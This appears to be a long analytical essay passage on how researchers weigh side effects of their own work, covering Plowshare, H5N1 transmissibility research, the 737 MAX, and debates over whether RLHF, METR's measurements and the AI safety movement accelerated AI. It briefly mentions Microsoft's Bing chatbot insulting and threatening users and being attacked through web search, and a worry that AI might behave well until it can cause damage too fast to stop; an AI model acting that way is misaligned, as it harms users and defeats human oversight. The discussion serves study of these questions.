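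People outside the laboratory made many of the corrections. Promoters described the site of a planned harbour in Alaska as far from where anyone lived, although an Inupiat community was 48 kilometres away. Its residents organised against the plan, and biologists at the University of Alaska pointed out that nobody had arranged to study the effects on wildlife. The AEC then paid for 42 environmental studies, which confirmed that radioactive material could pass from lichens to caribou and then to people who ate the caribou. The AEC never built the harbour. In 1970 a federal commission that had spent years studying a new canal across Central America advised the government not to count on nuclear excavation.

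The gas projects came closest to success. In 1969 the Rulison explosion in Colorado released as much gas in a month as the region normally produced in six years, but the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the AEC wouldn't let the company sell it. By 1974 the government and its partners had invested about $82 million in three gas tests. Analysts expected 25 years of production to recover only 15–40% of that. Other ways of fracturing rock were also improving, and the programme ended in 1975.

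Plowshare's supporters were right that a nuclear explosion could free trapped gas, but they gave too little weight to whether anybody would want to buy it, the kind of oversight Merton described. Livermore's own *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concluded that proving any peaceful use in the United States would take more research and development. That conclusion could be read as an admission of failure or as an argument for more funding.

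### Research on dangerous pathogens

In late 2011 virologists learned that teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Natural H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections.

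The researchers argued that the work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild and prepare vaccines before a pandemic. Critics, many of them epidemiologists, replied that officials couldn't reliably predict a strain's behaviour from a list of mutations, and that safer experiments could provide much of the same knowledge. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later reported using the findings to assess new strains. Their report supports the claim that the work was useful, but doesn't show how much worse the assessments would have been without it.

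The two sides' estimates of the danger differed enormously. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) started with the rate at which staff in American high-security laboratories had caught infections, about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied it by the chance that such an infection would spread widely, which they put at 5% to 60%. This gave each laboratory doing this work a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 of causing a pandemic. Allowing for how many people a pandemic might kill, they expected an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

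Fouchier replied in 2015 that figures from ordinary laboratories didn't apply to his, which had extra safeguards. He calculated that an outbreak would start there less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that he had no good evidence for how much each safeguard reduced the risk. The calculation may also understate the risk because one careless or exhausted worker can defeat several safeguards at once.

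Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a risk estimate that small should also account for the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per year. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, about 3,300 times his estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is uncertain too, since it rests on a handful of past infections and a guess about how such infections would spread.

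An American advisory board of scientists and security experts first asked the journals to leave out key details, then approved revised papers in March 2012, with a vote of 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work for about a year. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain experiments on flu and two other viruses. It hired the consulting company Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits. Gryphon found too little data on human error in laboratories to support firm estimates of absolute risk, so it mainly compared the risks of different kinds of work.

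The government resumed funding in 2017 under a new review system, but let the agency funding the research decide which proposals to refer for review. By early 2023 it had referred only a few. A presidential order in May 2025 again halted federal funding for this kind of dangerous research until officials could write a stricter policy.

Events haven't settled this dispute the way the shuttle's flight record settled the one about shuttle risk. No known outbreak has come from the ferret experiments, but a few years without one are consistent with both sides' figures. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, and even a firm answer wouldn't establish the risk in Fouchier's laboratory.

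### The Boeing 737 MAX

To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing updated its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and let airlines avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. But the new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing first intended MCAS for rare situations, then gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

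The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, including much of the safety analysis. FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

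In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the crash killed 189 people. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA relied on a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days later. Congress later tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers.

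Unlike in the NASA case, the FAA had an alarming estimate before the second accident, but it still underestimated how urgently it had to act. It had also delegated some of its work to Boeing employees, which weakened the check on Boeing's assumptions. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the employees doing this work who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

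There is a reasonable case for delegation. Manufacturers' engineers know a new aircraft far better than any regulator, and the FAA said in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff. American regulators had delegated parts of certification for decades while flying became much safer. The arrangement failed badly with the 737 MAX, but that doesn't mean delegated approvals are usually worse than direct ones.

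### Fields that overrated the danger or corrected themselves

Researchers sometimes overestimate the risks of their own work. In 1974 leading molecular biologists paused some of their experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and asked colleagues to do the same, because they feared creating new diseases. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, the US National Institutes of Health adopted strict safety rules. Within a few years, further experiments and experience suggested that most of the work was much less dangerous than the biologists had feared, and officials relaxed the rules. Given what the biologists knew in 1974, the pause may still have been sensible.

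Nuclear engineers had also sometimes overstated the harm from accidents. Rasmussen's team wrote that earlier studies had deliberately maximised their estimates of the consequences of a reactor accident. A worst-case study can be useful for planning, but it misleads people who treat it as a forecast.

Feynman also found a group inside NASA that judged its own work well. The shuttle's computers ran more than 250,000 lines of code, and a separate team tested every change the way a suspicious customer would. The testers had found only about six errors, and they treated each one as very serious and investigated its origin. Feynman thought the system was "of the highest quality", with no sign of the slipping standards he saw in the boosters and engines. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

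Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies had set up their own institute to promote high safety standards, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The Nuclear Energy Institute represents the industry, so its praise deserves some scepticism. Wellock, who works for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a more telling change. The accident revived risk assessment methods that the commission had nearly abandoned. Engineers could now use them to find weak points because nobody needed them to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

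### Why famous failures are a skewed sample

A survey of famous failures will make experts look more optimistic than they are, because governments set up commissions after disasters and rarely investigate estimates that were too pessimistic. Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster for each of 1,000 technologies, but the true risk is 1 in 100 for half of them and 1 in 10,000 for the other half. The riskier 500 will produce about five disasters, and the safer 500 will probably produce none. A historian who studied only the disasters would conclude that experts always underestimate danger, although half of their estimates were too high.

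Claims about benefits have the same problem. Plowshare is a well-known example of weapons scientists overselling a civil use for their work. The AEC also promoted radioactive materials for medicine, which hospitals now use routinely, but few people remember that as a case of experts judging their own field correctly.

Even within a famous case, people tend to repeat the most extreme figure. NASA's 1 in 100,000 is much better known than the engine builders' 1 in 10,000 or the consultant's 1 or 2 in 100. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because detailed records exist, and that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

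A fairer test would compare every forecast of a given kind with what happened, whether or not there was a disaster. Cross and Vesely's work on rockets comes closer to this than the accident reports because it draws on the historical record of launches, including successes. It suggests that optimism about a new vehicle's first flights is common, even though rocket engineers usually learn within minutes whether a launch has failed.

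## How side effects are counted in one case, training models on human feedback

Safety researchers have no equivalent of a launch record to show whether their work has sped up AI, so they have to estimate it. Few have published numerical estimates. One exception is the argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI's alignment team used to make GPT-3 follow instructions.

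### What the method does and where it came from

In RLHF, a model writes several answers to the same request and contractors choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Usually, if two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))). A one-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The developers then adjust the original model by trial and error so that its answers score higher. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written or selected, without using scores.

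Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and expected the simple version to have problems. People can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a system might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to stop. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems.

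Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 to show that models could be trained on human feedback, and the first project succeeded. Applying the method to language models took longer. He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving built a team that finished a first language-model project in 2019, and Christiano then took over the team and brought the method close to being usable in products. He left in early 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

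### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended the work in early 2023, when ChatGPT's success had made the side effect hard to ignore. He argued that researchers can't study the harder problems of alignment productively until they have built the basic solution and watched it fail. More ambitious proposals use the same parts, especially a reward learned from a costly human judge.

He weighed these benefits against a harm he considered small. RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation and various cruder fixes worked nearly as well. As it became more important commercially, it also became more certain that somebody else would develop it. He also thought that holding AI back by keeping it unhelpful was a poor strategy, like opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will resent taxes more. Avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate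 AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not one of the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

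### Turning $10 billion into weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed this in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano at first found $10 billion unreasonable. He objected that if every event credited with transforming AI investment had the effect claimed for it, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Habryka then explained his estimate. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He thought it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50–125 billion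 of the variation, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. This share seemed modest to him for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano replied that he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and that he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection. The squares of independent effects add up, so if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred separate events could each move it by $10 billion without exceeding the total variation (100 × 10² = 100²).

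Christiano then guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, by one to two weeks. He put the effect at less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and guessed that each dollar therefore counted three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka reached 8–16 by also including a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and the effect of the new investment attracting further investment.

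The total matters as much as the multiplier. Another commenter doubted that companies could hire fast enough to spend hundreds of billions, and guessed that the major ones would invest about $50 billion in 2023. On that total, an extra $10 billion is an increase of 20%. At Christiano's own rate of conversion, it would bring AGI forward by eight to ten weeks with no multiplier at all. (Someone who thinks companies can't spend money that quickly would probably doubt the extra $10 billion too.)

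### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

All these figures concern ChatGPT. To estimate how much the research contributed to them, one has to know how well ChatGPT would have done with a different training method.

Contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study preferred the largest RLHF model's answers to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The figure fell to about 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples. The contractors also preferred RLHF to supervised fine-tuning alone. RLHF was clearly an improvement, but how large the improvement looks depends on the baseline, and the original GPT-3 without that prompt is the wrong baseline for estimating counterfactual impact. A preference for one answer over another also does not translate directly into customers or investment.

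OpenAI had also sold access to two later models that allow a closer comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. One user in the discussion found ChatGPT obviously better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, while another, who worked with the models most days, had noticed the big jump earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may also have had different underlying training data, so even comparing these two doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

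In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, and it soon insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a test of the next-best method after RLHF, and concluded that it produced an "economically unviable" product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that two earlier models without RLHF did not. Branwen pointed out that users were also attacking the chatbot through its web search, which ordinary tests leave out. Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training wouldn't bring Bing up to ChatGPT's standard.

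The Bing case is weak evidence because it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot. But it suggested how both sides could be partly right. RLHF might improve a typical answer only slightly and still prevent many of the worst answers, which matter a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The speed-ups from ChatGPT's release fall within the two men's ranges, and the percentages in the middle columns are illustrative.

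| Speed-up from ChatGPT's release | Share due to RLHF | Share that others would not have supplied | Speed-up due to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10% | 20% | 7 hours |
| 12 weeks | 10% | 20% | 1.7 days |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 20% | 8 days |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 80% | 34 days |

The last result is 120 times the first. Christiano and Habryka did most of their arithmetic on the number of weeks, which accounts for a factor of six. The remaining factor of 20 comes from two questions that they argued about but gave hardly any numbers for.

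Neither of them estimated the benefit in the same units. Christiano said that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was not a major harm, because people did so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018. That may be right, but even an exact estimate of the acceleration wouldn't show whether the work was net-negative without an estimate of how many weeks of safety progress RLHF was worth.

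### "We are a small share"

Christiano's defence uses three arguments that people in AI safety also apply to many other projects. One is that there are too few safety researchers to have much effect on the pace of AI. In another online exchange, he gave a rough estimate that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up the field by less than 1%. He thought that even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and compete for the same computing power.

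The argument is sound when a side effect is roughly proportional to the number of people involved. It fails when a few ideas account for most of the progress and safety researchers produce a disproportionate share of those ideas. An investigator could check this by listing the main advances of a period and who made them. If safety teams appeared on the list repeatedly, that would refute the presumption.

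A team's share of a field depends on how broadly the field is defined. In 2019, OpenAI's RLHF team was a tiny part of the world's AI researchers, but a much larger part of the few people training big language models on human preferences. Someone who wants a reassuring answer can use the broader definition without saying anything false.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano, the AI safety company Conjecture warns that small accelerations would soon add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. If 1,000 researchers each bring dangerous AI forward by one hour, together they bring it forward by about six weeks. Their benefits add up too, so the total acceleration doesn't settle whether the work is worthwhile. But a researcher can't dismiss an hour of harm as negligible and then count an equally small benefit in full.

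### "Someone else would do it"

If another team was about to make the same discovery, the first team's counterfactual impact is only that the discovery came sooner. This argument is good when there is evidence of a second team, but much weaker when the only evidence is that the idea now looks obvious.

Habryka noted that no company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. Christiano answered that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if colleagues had argued that the method would speed up commercialisation.

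Both sides also cite the history of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says that a small circle of hobbyists knew about it for years before AI companies began training models to do it, and that this delay slowed progress considerably. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano recalls that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release. He thinks it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick didn't yet work very well. The two accounts are compatible. If such ideas are easy to find but slow to spread, a researcher who publicises one may speed up AI more than the person who thought of it.

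People who argue that others would have developed a technique anyway can check their reasoning by assuming the same date for that development when they count benefits and when they count harms. This guards against the one-sided reasoning that Richard Ngo criticises in his history of alignment research. One critic told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work could have done no good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is true of the work's harms as well as its benefits.

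The two effects can still differ in size for a legitimate reason. Suppose a safety team develops a method 18 months before anyone else would have, but the available models are too weak for commercial use until the last three of those months. Safety researchers get 18 extra months to study the method, while products that use it arrive only three months sooner. Christiano's case is roughly like this, since his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important.

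He also thought the best argument against his own impact was that most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on models like GPT-3 and began to work only later. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to become interesting with fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. If the same were true in the example, the safety researchers would have had little use for the first 15 months. They could have waited for someone else to develop the method while they worked on things that suited smaller models.

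### "Better now than later"

An overhang is a gap between what existing technology could do and what people have got it to do so far. If safety researchers leave one open, somebody may close it suddenly later, when AI is more dangerous and there is less time to react. Using up the easy improvements early should make later progress slower and steadier.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* gives numbers for improvements to agents built out of language models. Christiano guesses that speeding up these improvements by one day now would slow later progress by about half a day, and considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thinks a day is worth at least twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because people will then be studying real failures and governments will be paying attention.

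If each day lost now gives back c days later, and a later day is worth v present days, the trade is worthwhile when c × v is greater than 1. If c is 0.5 and v is 2, the gain equals the loss. If c stays at 0.5 and v is 3, each day lost now brings a net gain worth half a present day. If c is 0.1, the trade is worthwhile only if a later day is worth more than ten present days.

Christiano notes in a footnote that c must average zero across all forms of AI progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings the end point forward by one day. A neglected area may have a high c because companies will invest in it heavily later. But not every area can be above average, so anyone who uses this argument has to explain why their own area is.

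Conjecture objects that nobody can close an overhang without discovering what AI systems can do, which is itself capabilities progress. It also argues that a small push early on an exponential curve has large consequences later. The push does add more to capabilities as time passes, but it brings every later milestone forward by the same amount. If capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 1%, that amount is about five days, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. The discovery would have a larger effect on timing only if it also sped up growth, for example by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away, as Habryka feared ChatGPT had done.

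To refute the overhang argument, someone would have to show that AI progress after an early push was no slower than it would have been without the push. Nobody can make that comparison, and nobody can measure the value of a later day. A researcher can therefore choose plausible values of c and v that justify almost any acceleration. Conjecture wants a much higher standard of proof for such arguments, because people who find them gain money and prestige.

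When a critic compared Christiano's reasoning to the case for dangerous virus research, Christiano conceded that people probably underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the least worried people end up doing it. He thought outside oversight was a reasonable response. He worries more that safety research in general may achieve nothing than that it may do harm.

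### Whether METR's measurements speed up AI

The same arguments have come up over METR, whose work includes no training method. METR is best known for its "time horizon" measure of AI models. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, and warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

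In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 47), David Rein of METR says its main concern is that AI systems could take over most of the work of improving AI, making progress too fast for companies to check whether new systems are safe. METR measures how well models do software and research tasks because this should give some warning of such a change.

*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who built one of METR's test tasks, argues that the time-horizon graph probably increases the risk. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia presented the graph's trend as the exponential curve to bet on, and other investors tend to follow Sequoia. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, later called his law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy,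 because companies invested enough to keep up with it.

A reader replied that the graph, published in March 2025, couldn't have influenced the models released before then, which already followed the trend. This shows that the graph didn't create the trend, but not that it has had no effect since. The same reader compared AI scaling laws to laws of physics, which don't depend on what anyone wants. That comparison is less convincing, since Rein himself regards the trend as closer to an economic model, produced by competing firms that keep putting in more resources. Publicity could affect how much they put in.

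Beth Barnes, METR's founder, responded to the worry that METR's tests speed up AI development in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that METR had about ten researchers, and that the large AI companies mostly seemed to know already what METR found in their models. METR also published too few tasks for companies to train on directly. If its tests were speeding up projects worth billions, she argued, METR should be able to sell them for very large sums. She accepted that METR's results might still prompt smaller developers to automate more of their research.

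These replies are a good answer to the charge that METR gives the companies technical help. Critics make this charge because METR has to build good agents to find out what a model can do, and others could copy them. A defender noted that METR's considerable work on its agents had gained less than waiting six months for a better model. But the size of METR's staff is weak evidence about how a famous graph affects investors, since even a team too small to outbuild a large company can write something they widely read.

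Barnes also offered a different way of counting, based on how much safety work people have done by the time AI becomes dangerous. Public awareness of AI's abilities increases investment in both safety and capabilities. Suppose AI will become dangerous in ten years and people do 100 units of safety work a year, or 1,000 in total. If publicity brings that date forward by a year but raises the yearly amount to 120, the total rises to 1,080. If it raises the yearly amount only to 105, the total falls to 945. Publicity that shortens the period from ten years to nine has to increase yearly safety work by more than 11% to be worthwhile.

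Christiano, who encouraged the project that became METR, made a "wild guess" in 2023 that sharing information about capabilities does five to ten times as much good as harm. He thought acceleration did little harm, partly because he believed speed would matter much more later than it did then. He also argued that people who build language models already have a good sense of the models' abilities, so the information is most useful to people outside the field. The essay on the graph reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author thinks investors and AI companies have more use for the graph than the public does, though governments may benefit too. Counting who cites the graph can't show which view is right, because Sequoia might have invested just as much without it, and governments might have done just as little.

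Ajeya Cotra asked a larger group a related question in 2023, before Open Philanthropy offered funding for better measurements of what language models can do. She expected such work to bring powerful AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed this, and she wanted to know whether her view was an example of the unilateralist's curse. Of the 47 experienced people she asked, 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn.

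That is a clear majority of those who answered, and it included several people who usually worry about acceleration, such as Habryka, who leaned positive. But Cotra chose the participants herself, worked for a major funder of their field and didn't make the survey anonymous, so some critics may have softened their answers or not replied. She also disclosed being married to Christiano, who ran METR's parent organisation at the time, and she excluded METR's team from applying for the money. The survey makes it less likely that Cotra was acting on a view that few of her colleagues shared, but it can't correct an error that most of them made.

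## Whether the AI safety movement sped up the race it feared

The people who developed RLHF belonged to the wider AI safety movement. Some members of that movement now make a larger charge against it, that people who feared a race to build powerful AI helped to found, fund and staff the companies now competing in it. Most of these links are on the public record, but it is much harder to show how much they affected the race.

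### The origins of the three companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg had been active on LessWrong in its early days and had given talks warning about AGI, as Ngo notes in *What just happened?*. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk, was another early investor.

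Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control AGI alone. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and started Anthropic in 2021, saying it would put safety first. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round. Most of the money in the next round came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a leading donor to AI safety.

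None of this proves that the companies needed the movement in order to exist. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". That is better evidence than a shared conference because Altman took part in the decision, but he may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who was publicly attacking OpenAI at the time. Other laboratories did not need such a push. *did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to an earlier essay by Ngo, points out that Yann LeCun co-founded Facebook's AI laboratory and still rejected the movement's arguments in 2024.

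The evidence is stronger about what safety-minded people did once they were inside AI labs. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was supplying, when a few dozen chips still counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Four of Anthropic's founders also helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size.

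### Ngo's account of "pragmatic alignment"

In his August 2026 essay, Ngo tries to explain how people who feared AGI came to do this work. Under what he calls "pragmatic alignment", researchers justified their projects by the good consequences they expected, accepted similar arguments from one another, and almost never accused anyone of misusing them. As a result, he argues, "alignment research" came to include much of the work of building better AI.

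Ngo's history begins at OpenAI. Around 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, who was then at DeepMind, had proposals for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. They went on to build RLHF, and Ngo sees little in the papers on it that a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done differently. Amodei argued that safety research needed stronger language models to work on, and pushed to build them. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this internally. By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. He presented it as an alignment project because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several safety researchers joined. One researcher later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

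DeepMind's leaders had expected AGI to come from agents that learned in virtual worlds, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* credits Irving, who arrived from OpenAI in 2019, with changing their minds. In 2020 Irving and a colleague began work on DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which became important for Google's later Gemini models.

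Ngo recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, so speeding up their development was good for safety. He doubts that they were sincere, because safety researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models. This inference is weak, because someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error and still accept a little of that training for a model that has learned mostly from human writing.

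For its first paper, Anthropic set out to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The team had to build one because none was available to study. Ngo thinks it is absurd to describe building the forerunner of a commercial product as tackling alignment directly. He sees the same problem in Anthropic's current effort to automate alignment research, because a model that is better at alignment research will also be better at capabilities research.

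People at each company could say that somebody else would build these systems if they didn't. Ngo replies that the "somebody else" was often another safety researcher making the same argument. Suppose three companies are each about to release the first popular chatbot. Each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change almost nothing, but if all three withdrew, the chatbot would arrive two years later.

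Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back to avoid speeding up the race. Ngo credits the company for this. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint did little to delay the race.

Ngo is just as critical of the argument that using up an overhang early makes later progress slower and safer. He says people applied it to whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other part would hold progress back. Safety advocates have found reasons to increase investment, improve algorithms and ease visas for AI researchers. If they speed up every input, nothing is left to slow progress later. A commenter called Lukas objected that Ngo had misread the argument. Lukas said its defenders had always accepted that dangerous AI would arrive sooner, but expected progress to be slower once it was close, because companies would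 have fewer chips by then. This correction is fair, but the argument fails if early successes lead companies to buy chips faster. Lukas granted that this could undermine it.

### Silence, and Ngo's part in it

The other half of Ngo's explanation is that the community rarely criticised powerful people. He singles out Christiano, whose thoughtfulness lent credibility to OpenAI's strategy, and says he can find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there. Ngo adds that he did no better, and that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined. While writing the essay, he found he had once strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

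Ngo also remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the danger of an overhang in computing power. He says he flinched away from doubting this. He fully changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

Ngo retracted his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper. One reader had pointed out that OpenAI withheld the results for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing them. Ngo replied that he had inferred Amodei's view from Amodei's role as team leader. He did not remove an earlier passage that treats the paper's release as a sign that Amodei had no coherent plan. The mistake is a reason for caution about the rest of the history, because Ngo often infers what people wanted from what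 their teams did.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that the essay "correctly captures many dynamics" but that it doesn't describe his own reasoning. He recalls telling the people involved that the case for WebGPT as safety work was obviously poor. His recollection supports Ngo's account of the arguments people were using, but also shows that some people objected, at least in private.

### Did the research make things worse?

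Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most detailed defence. He said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, so if those choices made things worse, he ought to change his own career. He agreed that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable and that the overhang arguments look poor in hindsight, but he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero.

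Marks argued that AI could be in a worse state than it is. He said that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that many write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor, and that they are somewhat useful for tasks with no checkable answer, including safety research. He credited part of this to the decision to build AI from language models. He also defended starting with RLHF, because without a simple method to compare against, nobody could tell whether a more complicated one added anything.

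Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. He said he couldn't work out the net effect, because that would mean evaluating the kind of counterfactuals he considers unreliable. But if nobody can estimate these counterfactuals, Ngo can't show that the research did net harm any more than Marks can show that it did good.

Lukas made a similar point. The researchers Ngo criticises had mostly accepted that speeding up AI was bad but argued that other effects outweighed it, so refuting them requires some estimate of both that harm and the other effects. A commenter called Tom suggested a narrower charge, that the community had set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and might have failed at that even if it did good overall. He guessed that about 90% of Anthropic's staff were working on capabilities, whereas most might have been working on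 alignment if safety-minded people had refused to do capabilities work.

Lukas replied that this compares the movement with a better version of itself. He doubted that alignment would be further along at today's level of capability if the movement had never existed. Tom agreed. Ngo then restated his main complaint as one about reasoning. People had defended work that advanced capabilities with so many convenient arguments that he no longer trusted their judgement of it.

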